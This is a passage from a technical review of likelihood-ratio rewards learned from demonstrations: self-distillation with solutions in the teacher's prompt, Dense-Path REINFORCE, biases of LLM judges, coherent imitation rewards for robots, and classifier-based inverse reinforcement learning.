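The cancellation is also incomplete. In the main experiments, the right solutions came from the dataset and the wrong ones from the student. The contrast can remove the effect of seeing a solution in the prompt, but not differences between the dataset's writing and the student's. The method allows both kinds of solution to come from the student, which should cancel more of the style.

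### Lost words of doubt

The teacher can penalise useful words simply because it has been shown the answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) scored the same student responses with a teacher that saw the solution and one that didn't. In one response that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a log ratio of −12.70, meaning it assigned the word a probability over 300,000 times lower than the student did. It also penalised "Maybe" and "But wait". These examples come from a few chosen passages, but the effect also appeared in the text that trained students wrote.

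The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, and varied only whether the teacher saw the solution. Accuracy is the average over three maths competitions.

| Training | Accuracy | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| Larger teacher that saw only the question | 39.2% | 3.79 |
| Larger teacher that also saw the solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |

Adding the solution turned a small gain into a small loss. Kaur and colleagues tested five reasoning models as their own teachers, and accuracy fell in all five, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. The losses appeared mainly when the models could write very long responses. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as before or better. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing the full solution.

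Kaur and colleagues do not claim that the missing words caused the losses, but the explanation is plausible. Someone who already knows the answer has no reason to write "wait", while someone who doesn't may need to stop and check. If that is right, the penalty on "wait" reflects a difference in what the two copies of the model know, rather than the demonstrator's goal or writing habits.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) describes the limit this places on training. If the teacher's next token depends on information $R$ that the student can't work out, the student's best option is to match the average of the teacher's predictions over the possible values of $R$. The remaining loss is the mutual information between the token and $R$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example,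 if the solution makes the teacher certain of either 17 or 21, and the student can't tell which, the student should give each a probability of one half. The average loss is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however long training lasts.

### Wrong and unrelated solutions

If the shift reflects the expert's intent, it should depend on the demonstration's content. Li, Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing the solution in the teacher's prompt. The table shows how far each replacement moved the teacher from the student before training, averaged over ten models. It also shows how training then changed the accuracy of five models, in percentage points.

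| In the teacher's prompt | KL divergence per token | Change in accuracy, 256-token training responses | Change in accuracy, 1,024-token training responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.016 | −3.7 | −5.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 0.054 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Full solution | 0.108 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

Showing the teacher an unrelated solution shifted its predictions half as much as showing it the correct solution, and much more than showing it the correct answer alone. With longer responses, the unrelated solution did no more harm than the correct one. The size of the shift was also a poor predictor of its value. Adding a full reasoning trace to the solution raised the divergence to 0.179 but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy after training.

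Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when its teacher was shown correct final answers to a set of problems with whole-number answers. It also rose, to 42.2% and 40.8%, with two kinds of wrong answer. OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy fell by a similar amount in every case. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the student learned what the demonstration was meant to show.

Hossain and colleagues divided the gap between teacher and student into parts. In Qwen3-1.7B, 55.0% came from the prompt format that turns on thinking mode, 15.4% from the block that introduces the solution and its instructions, and 29.6% from the solution itself. In Qwen3-4B, the solution's share was 17.3%. The largest part arose because only the teacher's prompt turned thinking on. Without that part, the solution would account for about two thirds of the remaining gap in Qwen3-1.7B, if the other parts stayed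 the same.

The teacher does use the content of the solution when it writes, even though other features of the prompt account for most of the difference in its probabilities. Hossain and colleagues cut off failed responses partway and had the 1.7B model finish them. It reached the right answer 37% of the time without a solution, 32% with an unrelated solution and 77% with the right one.

### Choosing the better continuation

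Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether the reward can pick out better reasoning. They took student responses to maths problems and cut each one off just before a verified error. The student model then generated four 128-token continuations for each response. One method selected the continuation that was most probable under the student model, and the other selected the one with the highest log ratio between teacher and student probabilities, averaged over its tokens. The researchers completed each selected continuation four times and recorded how often it led to a correct answer.

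| Qwen3 model | Selected by student's likelihood | Selected by log ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 57.4% | 63.1% | +5.7 |
| 4B | 73.7% | 74.3% | +0.7 |
| 8B | 80.5% | 79.3% | −1.2 |

Only the smallest model's result is statistically reliable, and a second dataset showed no reliable difference at any model size. This is the most direct test of the in-context reward, because it compares responses that the student wrote and uses an outside measure of success. Larger models left less room for improvement, but the log ratio should still have shown some advantage if it tracked correctness well.

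The same teachers were very good at solving problems when shown the solution. Seeing it raised the 8B model's success rate from zero to 58.6% on problems it had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, the teachers caught only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, even with the right solution in view. A teacher's success shows that it can use the demonstration, but doesn't establish that its probabilities identify mistakes in other responses, which Shenfeld and colleagues' checks did not test.

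### Large gains from a style-heavy signal

The gains Shenfeld and colleagues report are compatible with most of these criticisms, because their demonstrations supplied something the model lacked. It hadn't been trained on text about the disasters of 2025, and it often chose the wrong tool. In competition maths, by contrast, the models could already solve many of the problems, and a written solution mostly made the teacher's text shorter and more confident. Kaur and colleagues note that they didn't test whether models learn new skills and facts, which is what SDFT was designed for.

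As the closing-phrase example showed, a model can still learn substance from a reward that puts most of its weight on style. The style becomes a problem when it interferes with the substance, as it may when a reasoning model stops checking its work.

Some of the gains in maths come from the prompt format rather than the solutions. Qiu and Agarwal found their largest improvements when the teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode and the student didn't. After 100 training steps, students whose teacher saw only the problem outscored those whose teacher also saw the solution by 15.2 percentage points at 4B and 8.6 at 8B.

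Hossain and colleagues usually showed the teacher one of the student's own failed attempts instead of a solution, and they trained only on responses that reached the right answer. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, while the gain from ordinary OPSD fell from 3.05 points at 1.7B to 0.14 at 8B. Their method used the answer checker to select which responses were worth learning from, which the demonstration was supposed to do.

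The solution's signal evidently still includes something worth learning, mixed with something harmful. Qiu and Agarwal also tested a variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. After 100 steps, this variant left Qwen3 models 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy, while the standard method left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below it.

The in-context assumption therefore seems reasonable when the demonstration supplies knowledge the model lacks, but doubtful when it mainly provides an answer the model would otherwise have to work out. The effect of model size is less clear. SDFT's lead over SFT grew with model size while OPSD's benefit shrank, but the two comparisons used different tasks and baselines. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters.

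### What carries over to fine-tuned models

Some of these faults depend on the prompt. A fine-tuned model has no such text in its prompt, so it should write "Based on the text" only if the demonstrators did. The part of the signal that comes from the thinking format also disappears if both models receive the same prompt. The loss of words of doubt, such as "wait", is mostly a prompt effect too, since Kaur and colleagues' larger teacher, which had different weights from the student, barely changed the use of "wait" until its prompt included the solution.

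There are two exceptions. If demonstrators present polished solutions without their false starts, SFT will directly make doubt less probable, and the shortened responses of Olmo-3-7B-Think suggest that this can happen. A fine-tuned model may also have memorised the answers to its training questions, leaving it in much the same position as a teacher with the solution. Developers can reduce that risk by computing the reward only on new questions. They can't do this with the in-context reward, which in the form tested here needs a demonstration for every question it scores.

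The concentration on style also appears when the teacher has different weights from the student and isn't given a solution. Pan and colleagues compared two such teachers with the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was a heavily tuned chat model and the other was a base model with some reinforcement learning on maths. The chat model differed most from the student at the end-of-text marker and at tokens such as "The", "Thus" and paragraph breaks. The maths model differed most at digits, symbols and words such as "subsets", though commas and brackets were also among the tokens where it differed most.

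The chat model scored slightly higher on maths, averaging 34.9% against the maths model's 32.5%. But its student reached only 15.7%, while the maths model's student reached 20.7%. The difference in style is a likely reason, although the maths model may also have been closer to the student in other ways. Lin and colleagues had already compared tuned and base models and found stylistic shifts concentrated near the start of a response, so neither pattern requires a demonstration in the prompt.

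The contrastive remedy may also carry over, although Pan and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply directly when the teacher has no solution to replace. A developer could fine-tune one model on right answers and another on wrong answers by the same writers, then use the second as the reference. In the "Sure, Paris" example, both models would learn to open with "Sure", so the opening would add almost nothing to the score, which would depend on the choice between Paris and Lyon. The wrong answers would need to cover many kinds of mistake, for the same reason that a single wrong solution in the prompt was unreliable.

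## What happens when models are trained on the reward

If a likelihood-ratio reward tracks what the demonstrators wanted, training a model on it should make the model better at doing what they wanted. Li, Vu and colleagues tested this with a method called Dense-Path REINFORCE. GPT-4o preferred the resulting models to ordinary SFT models in 55% to 67% of comparisons. But language models had written the demonstrations, so some of the gain could come from a style that GPT-4o prefers. Success is measured more cleanly in robotics, because a robot either completes its task or doesn't. A similar reward has produced large gains there.

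### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public dataset of tasks with machine-written answers. They saved a copy of each model halfway through fine-tuning to use as the reference. They then had each fully tuned model write new responses to the same prompts and trained it on them with reinforcement learning, using the log-likelihood ratio between the tuned model and the halfway copy as the reward.

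The method is "dense" because every token has its own reward. Training raises or lowers the probability of token $t$ in proportion to the total reward from that token to the end of the response:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

An opening word therefore gets credit for everything that follows it, as well as for its own log ratio.

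The first three columns of the table show how often GPT-4o preferred the new model to the SFT model on three sets of open-ended instructions, with ties counting as half a win. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. For MT-Bench, a language model also acts as the judge, scoring conversations from 1 to 10.

| Base model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA prompts | MT-Bench after SFT | MT-Bench after further training |
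|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74 | 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83 | 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23 | 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32 | 5.54 |

These win rates are unlikely to be due to chance. AlpacaEval has 805 questions and Arena-Hard has 500, so the standard errors are at most about 1.8 and 2.2 percentage points, though these don't include variation between training runs. The new models also kept their lead on the LIMA prompts at every sampling temperature tested. If training had only made the models' outputs less random, sampling from the SFT model at a low temperature should have removed most of the gap.

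The results depend heavily on how training assigns the reward to tokens. In a second version, Li, Vu and colleagues gave the whole reward at the end of the response, so each token also got credit for the tokens before it. In theory that extra credit averages out to zero, because a token can't affect what came earlier, and only makes training noisier. Yet this version of Mistral won only 46.6% to 49.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, while the dense version won about 60%. Since the total reward was the same in both versions, a poor result from one training run is weak evidence against a reward.

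### What the reference model cancels

Without a reference model, the reward is just the response's log probability under the tuned model. With this reward, Llama's win rates fell to between 46.0% and 49.8%, and win rates across all four models ranged from 40.3% to 50.6%. Every MT-Bench score was lower than after SFT alone.

Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to raw log probabilities favouring short responses. They prove this bias for a simple case in which stopping is always at least as probable as any other next token, but they don't report response lengths. Another possible cause is that, with almost no KL penalty, this reward pushes the model towards the single most probable response to each prompt, which may be bland as well as short.

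Win rates also depended on the reference checkpoint, and were highest when the reference had seen about half of the SFT data. Li, Vu and colleagues suggest that an early reference makes the rewards large and noisy, while a late one is so close to the final model that little signal remains. Their explanation concerns the signal's size, but the checkpoint also determines its content, because the reference cancels out whatever the model had already learned by that point.

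Suppose the model in the "Sure, Paris" example learns the opening quickly and the answer slowly. The table uses invented probabilities, and the final model gives "Sure" 0.20 and "Paris" 0.60.

| Reference | "Sure" | "Paris" | Log ratio of "Sure" | Log ratio of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.41 |
| A quarter of the way through SFT | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
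| Halfway | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Near the end | 0.195 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Here the halfway reference removes most of the reward for the stylistic habit but only about half of the reward for the answer, so the answer now counts for relatively more. If the model had learned the answer first, the same reference would have cancelled the reward for the answer and left the reward for the habit.

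Either order is plausible. A stock phrase appears in many demonstrations and is easy to predict, so a model should learn it early. But in the thesis on learning dynamics, reworded versions of the demonstrated answers became less likely late in SFT, which suggests that the second half teaches exact wording. A halfway reference might therefore cancel the most obvious habits and keep subtler ones. The win rates can't settle this, because GPT-4o could be responding to style or substance. A direct check would be to score pairs of responses that differ only in a habit, and pairs that differ only in an error, against each checkpoint.

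Better evidence about the choice of reference comes from a setting with a known goal. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter teachers by reinforcement learning on maths or code, with a reward for correct answers. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the log ratio between a teacher and a reference model. When the reference was the student's starting model, the ratio mixed the effect of the teacher's training with every other difference between the larger and smaller models. Using the teacher's earlier version as the reference gave consistently better results in maths and code. This fits the theoretical point that a good reference shares everything with the tuned model except the goal.

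Researchers still disagree about which reference to use. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on image generation, argues for a slightly damaged reference, because one close to the teacher gives a weak signal. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses the original pretrained model as the reference in its own method, but compares that method with a version of Yang, Liu and colleagues' method that uses the fine-tuned student.

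### A machine judge of machine-written style

GPT-4o compared each new model with an SFT model trained on the same demonstrations. If GPT-4o's judgments favor the style of those demonstrations, the SFT model already benefited from that. But further training may have strengthened the style, because under the amplification formula, this training exaggerates any difference between the tuned model and the reference.

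Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much LLM judges favour models trained on text the judges wrote. They had three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. Each judge then compared the fine-tuned models.

Their score measures the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above the average. The score for the pair of judges is the mean of this percentage over the two students.

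For Mistral students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The results for Qwen were similar. Both large scores involve Gemini, so most of the bias may come from Gemini. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may judge answers similarly. These scores alone don't show that GPT-4o strongly favours its own students.

The bias was smaller when the judge was related to the model that wrote the data but was not the same model. It fell to 8.9% for close relations, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging models trained on GPT-4o's outputs, and to 2.8% for more distant ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo judging the same models. Open-Orca follows an earlier project that trained on GPT-4's explanations, so it probably has this weaker kind of link to GPT-4o. A bias of a few per cent could not easily explain a 60% win rate, but further training might increase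 the bias.

Part of the bias comes from surface features. Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove one kind of feature at a time, and used Gemini 2.0 as a judge in place of the older Gemini. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the students' style, 9.8% without their formatting and 11.2% without their wording. A small classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, although the judges could barely recognise their own students' work.

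Judges can also favour some styles regardless of who wrote the response. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text. In other pairs, one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge chose the Markdown or longer response, minus the share in which it chose the other.

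| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. This is fairly reassuring for Dense-Path REINFORCE, because GPT-4o, its judge, was the most neutral of the five. But the test used few pairs and covered only two features of style. GPT-4o could still favour a confident tone, a tidy summary or restating the question.

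Length bias also depends on the task. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.15 between its judge's scores and response length. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specialised models, but didn't score higher for it. The judge could still favour length somewhat if the longer answers were also worse, but the weak correlation makes a strong preference unlikely.

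### Evaluating the gain without the style

A fairer test of Dense-Path REINFORCE would first compare the length and formatting of responses before and after training. If the trained models write twice as much, the win rates need an adjustment for length, like the one already available for AlpacaEval. But that adjustment would be wrong if the demonstrators wanted fuller answers.

Another option is to have a third model rewrite both responses in one neutral style before judging, but this doesn't reliably reduce bias. When Li, Sun and colleagues paraphrased responses in comparisons with human labels, their measure of GPT-4's bias rose slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7. Correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3. A rewriting model can also fix mistakes or add its own quirks, so people would need to check a sample of the rewritten responses.

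The judges should include people and models unrelated to the source of the demonstrations. A useful control would be a model trained only to exaggerate the demonstrators' style, for example by rewarding what distinguishes their answers from plain rewrites of the same answers. If GPT-4o prefers this control to the SFT model nearly as often as it prefers the likelihood-ratio model to the SFT model, the win rates are weak evidence of better substance.

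Questions with known answers can be scored without the judge. Many of the tasks behind Open-Orca come from older benchmarks with reference answers, so testing accuracy on new examples of them would take little effort.

Yang, Liu and colleagues used automatic answer checkers in this way. When the student started from the same 4-billion-parameter model as the teacher, imitating the teacher raised its average on four maths competitions from 15.4% to 46.5%, close to the teacher's 46.0%. Giving the log ratio 25% more weight than imitation requires raised the student's average to 48.0%. Training the teacher for another 100 steps on correct answers raised the teacher's average to only 46.9%. On code, the student scored 62.1% with the extra weight, compared with 61.2% for the teacher.

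Extra weight of 25% corresponds to an exponent of 0.25 in the amplification formula. With an exponent of 0.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the student exploiting tokens with very large log ratios. Responses also kept getting longer as the weight increased, so gains in accuracy came with a possible artifact in length. Their teacher had been trained with a reward for correct answers, so the ratio already reflected that goal, which a ratio learned from demonstrations is not guaranteed to do.

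### Training robots on a log ratio

Robots can learn from demonstrations much as language models do. Behavioural cloning, the counterpart of SFT, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from what the robot observes. Small errors take the robot into situations that the demonstrator never encountered, where the policy makes larger errors.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, use the cloned policy to define a reward that helps the robot recover. Write $q(a \mid s)$ for the probability density that the cloned policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $p(a \mid s)$ for a prior that treats all actions as equally likely. The reward is

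$$r(s,a) = \alpha\,\bigl[\log q(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

where $\alpha$ sets its scale. They call it coherent because the cloned policy is already optimal for it at the matching level of regularisation. To improve on that policy, they lower the regularisation and let the robot practise.

The reward should be positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same situations, and zero in situations the demonstrations never covered. It is zero in those uncovered situations only if the cloned policy returns to the prior when it has no data. In the example below, the action lies between −1 and 1, the prior density is 0.5, $\alpha = 1$, and the other densities are invented.

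| Situation | Action | Density under the cloned policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The demonstrator's | 4 | 2.08 |
| Demonstrated | A different one | 0.01 | −3.91 |
| Unfamiliar, policy returns to the prior | Any | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, policy is overconfident | An extreme one | 20 | 3.69 |

In the last row, the robot gets a higher reward for entering an unfamiliar situation and making an extreme movement than for copying the demonstrator. Watson and colleagues found that in unfamiliar situations, ordinary networks often become confident in actions at the edge of the allowed range. They replaced the network's final layers with a wide layer of periodic functions, so that the policy approximately returns to the prior away from the data.

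Fine-tuned language models have no such safeguard. SFT changes their probabilities on unfamiliar text in ways nobody has specified, and the log ratio on that text can be far from zero. A base model is also a very different reference from a uniform prior, because it cancels much of what ordinary text has in common.

The sign of the reward also affects what a model learns. On tasks that end when the robot succeeds, a positive reward at each step encourages it to delay finishing. Watson and colleagues therefore subtract an upper bound so that every reward is negative, which encourages the robot to finish quickly. The length problem in text has the same cause, because adding a constant to every token's reward changes the response length that training favors, regardless of the length the demonstrators intended.

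With this reward, robots could solve complex control tasks from a single demonstration, even when the cloned policy alone didn't work. But on a harder task with camera images, the cloned policy failed despite many demonstrations, and so did training on the reward.

### Large behaviour models

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied an improved version to pi-0.5, a large model that controls robots from camera images and instructions. They fine-tuned pi-0.5 on 200 demonstrations per task, then froze it. A much smaller policy, cloned from the same demonstrations, supplied the reward and continued to learn. The robot carried out the average of the two models' actions.

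The table gives median success rates on six simulated tasks. The third column is for pi-0.5 when given 2,000 demonstrations instead, and the last is for ResFit, the strongest competing method, which learns from a reward for success.

| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5 with 2,000 demonstrations | Trained on the log ratio | ResFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | Not tested | 96% | 96% |
| Coffee | 78% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
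| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 76% | 80% | 94% |
| Threading | 14% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 54% | 27% | 0% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Training on the log ratio matched or improved on pi-0.5 in every task. The abstract reports at least 90% success on five tasks, but only four tasks reach that level in the table. The largest gain was in Threading, where pi-0.5 often failed to line up its grip before inserting the needle. On a real robot that had to push a cube along a track, the method succeeded almost every time after about 28 minutes of practice. Giving pi-0.5 the same amount of extra demonstration data raised its success rate to only about 50%.

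The reward probably explains much of the policy's success. Scherer and colleagues also trained the same small policy, with the same starting data, on a penalty of −1 for each step until success. Its success rate fell to 12% or less on every task except Square. The comparison is imperfect because they also changed the regularisation, but the log ratio clearly gave the robot useful guidance.

Some of that benefit may not carry over to text. A robot that practises learns how its actions affect objects, and the reward then helps it return to familiar situations. A language model learns nothing new about the world by adding a token to its response, so with the same reward it can at best reweight what its two versions already contain, as the amplification formula describes.

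### Success with the habits intact

The robotics results pass the third test set out at the start, that an independent measure of the goal should improve. The simulator checks whether the needle went through the hole, regardless of how the robot moved. Dense-Path REINFORCE passes less convincingly, because a judge's preference can reflect style as well as quality.

Even a perfect measure of success can't show that the reward ignores style, because it measures only whether the goal was met. Training can strengthen a goal and a habit together, as in the closing-phrase example. A robot that pauses before every grasp can still succeed every time. Scherer and colleagues warn that their method will reinforce poor habits in the demonstrations, such as hesitation. For five of the six tasks, software generated the 200 demonstrations from only ten originals, so one operator's habits could have appeared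 in a large share of them.

Their comparison of two ways of combining the models shows that the reward doesn't always track success. Averaging the models' actions succeeded at least as often as adding a correction to pi-0.5's action, but it left a wider gap in reward between its attempts and the demonstrations. The size of the gap therefore reflected how closely the movements resembled the demonstrator's as well as whether they worked. Similarly, when self-distillation taught a student model new facts, the student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text".

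An experiment could measure both effects by adding a harmless habit to the demonstrations. For robots, operators would record two sets of demonstrations with equal success rates, pausing for half a second before each grasp in one set. After training on each reward, the researchers would compare how often the robots succeed and how long they pause. For text, the researchers could use questions with known answers and end 60% of the demonstrated responses with a stock phrase. If accuracy rises while the phrase's frequency stays near 60%, the model has learned the goal without amplifying the habit. If the frequency rises towards 100%, the reward also favours the phrase, however much accuracy has improved.

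## Classifiers that tell demonstrations from model output

Instead of comparing the probabilities of two models, a developer can estimate the reward from text alone by training a classifier to tell demonstrations from a model's own responses. In theory, the best possible classifier recovers the same kind of likelihood ratio. But a classifier can tell them apart by recognising the author, so recent designs differ mainly in which texts they use as good and bad examples.

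### The same ratio by another route

Write $p_E(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the demonstrators write response $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model does. The classifier's output $D$ is its estimate of the probability that a response is a demonstration. With equal numbers of each kind, training maximises the following quantity, summed over all responses:

$$p_E \log D + \pi \log(1 - D)$$

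Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_E / D = \pi / (1 - D)$, so the best classifier is $D^* = p_E/(p_E + \pi)$. Its log-odds are then

$$\log \frac{D^*}{1 - D^*} = \log \frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The classifier's log-odds are a likelihood ratio with the demonstrators' distribution in the numerator, rather than that of a model tuned to imitate them. If the good examples instead come from the tuned model and the bad ones from the reference model, the log-odds equal the likelihood-ratio reward exactly. Beigi and colleagues used a five-way version of this identity to reconstruct known rewards.

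A real classifier may fall well short of this optimum. Suppose the demonstrators, like the tuned model in the closing-phrase example, are right 90% of the time and use the phrase 80% of the time, while the base model is right 60% of the time and uses the phrase 2% of the time.

| What the classifier has learned | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.693 | 50% |
| The phrase | 0.316 | 89% |
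| The phrase and correctness | 0.293 | 89% |

Once the classifier uses the phrase, also using correctness lowers its loss by only 0.022 and changes none of its decisions. Without the phrase, using correctness would have lowered the loss by 0.063. This is the shortcut problem that likelihood training largely avoids. A classifier that uses only the phrase gives right and wrong answers the same reward.

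### Learning who wrote the text

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) made an early attempt to align language models this way and warned about the problem. They had GPT-4 write responses to prompts from a public dataset on harmlessness and helpfulness, then fine-tuned much smaller models on them. They argue that a classifier can tell GPT-4's text from a small model's by GPT-4's choice of verbs or its formatting. To avoid this, they replace the demonstrations with samples from the fine-tuned model, so the good and bad examples come from two versions of one model, which write more alike.

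Each classifier was tested by having the SFT model, a version of GPT-2, generate several responses to each prompt and keeping the one to which the classifier gave the highest reward. A separate public reward model then scored the chosen responses for harmlessness. On this scale, the SFT model's responses averaged 1.79 without selection, and the demonstrations averaged 1.70.

| Reward used for selection | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
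|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: demonstrations against original model | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Classifier: demonstrations against SFT model | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Classifier: SFT model against original model | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| Likelihood ratio of SFT model to original model | 1.93 | 2.28 | 2.38 |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 |

The two classifiers trained on the demonstrations selected worse responses when they had more to choose from. Those responses also scored far below the demonstrations, so the classifiers weren't simply steering towards GPT-4's own level. The classifier trained with samples from the SFT model as good examples did almost as well as the likelihood ratio it estimates, and that ratio beat the reward model trained on human preferences. This is good evidence that a likelihood ratio can pick out better responses, though the measure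 is narrow. The researchers capped responses at 48 tokens, and a harmlessness scorer may rate any stock refusal highly.

GPT-4 judged the selected responses better than the SFT model's in 68% of harmlessness comparisons and worse in 18%. For helpfulness, the figures were 93% and 3%. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so responses selected by a reward that favoured its style might also have won many of these comparisons.

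The remedy doesn't remove style that SFT has already copied. The reward from the demonstrations splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log \frac{p_E}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \log \frac{p_E}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The first part covers everything that still distinguishes the demonstrators from the SFT model, and the second covers everything SFT taught. Using samples from the SFT model discards the first part. This removes verbs and formats that a small model couldn't reproduce, and the poor results in the second row of the table suggest that for GPT-2 the first part was mostly noise. But a stock phrase that the SFT model learned perfectly is entirely in the second part, so it keeps its full reward.

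Discarding the first part can also discard substance. If the demonstrators are right 95% of the time and the SFT model only 90%, the classifier can't learn that difference. Sun and van der Schaar didn't test rewards on responses that differed only in a copied habit, so their results don't show how much of the remaining reward is style.

### Learning the reward and the model together

A fixed reward exaggerates the demonstrators' habits because it keeps favoring them after the model shows them as often as the demonstrators do. Two papers update the reward as the model changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for the reward whose best model, under a KL penalty, makes the demonstrations most probable. Each update raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers the reward of a response from the current model. The model then trains on the new reward,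 and the cycle repeats.

In theory, the process ends when the model writes like the demonstrators. In the closing-phrase example, it would then use the phrase 80% of the time and be right 90% of the time, compared with 99.9% and 98.2% after further training on the fixed ratio. Matching the demonstrators therefore limits the improvement in accuracy as well as the growth of the habit. If the reward is flexible enough, the final reward is $\beta \log(p_E/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, and reusing it with a weaker KL penalty will amplify the phrase again.

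The experiments show modest gains. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT improved its average on six benchmarks from 59.5% to 61.0%. SPIN, an earlier method that the paper shows is a special case of its own, did equally well. These benchmarks have known answers, so a machine judge's stylistic bias can't explain the gain. Li, Li and colleagues ran a smaller test of the version with a separate reward model. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and trained the reward model once, then the language model, without alternating between the two.

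In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) do alternate between training the reward model and training the language model, and they keep the two separate throughout. They report better results than SFT and SPIN on summaries and chat, based partly on comparisons judged by ChatGPT. A separate reward model might also handle unfamiliar wording better, as explicit rewards did in the paraphrase tests. But both papers' methods reward every difference between the demonstrators and the model, and neither has a way to exclude a habit from the reward.

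### Labelling by the final answer

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train the classifier to separate right solutions from wrong ones instead of demonstrations from model output. In their method, R-AIRL, the good examples are the demonstrated solutions plus any of the model's own solutions that reach the same final answer. The bad examples are the model's other solutions plus demonstrated solutions with inserted errors, such as a flipped arithmetic sign or an altered number. Both classes then contain writing from the demonstrator and the model, so recognising who wrote a solution helps the classifier little. This applies the contrastive remedy, comparing right and wrong solutions in similar styles, to a classifier.

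In the closing-phrase example, suppose that each question has one demonstration, one corrupted copy of it that keeps the phrase, and eight solutions from the base model, 60% of which reach the demonstrated answer. The phrase then appears in about 15% of the good examples and 21% of the bad ones, so its log-odds fall from 3.69 in a plain comparison of demonstrations and model output to about −0.29.

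An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, shows a similar change. When every demonstration was labelled good and every model solution was labelled bad, the reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18, and the trained model got 31% of the problems right. Labelling by the final answer raised the correlation to 0.47 and accuracy to 56%. Adding the corrupted solutions raised the correlation to 0.54, and the reward's correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Very few of the studies measure substance and style separately for the same reward, as this one does.

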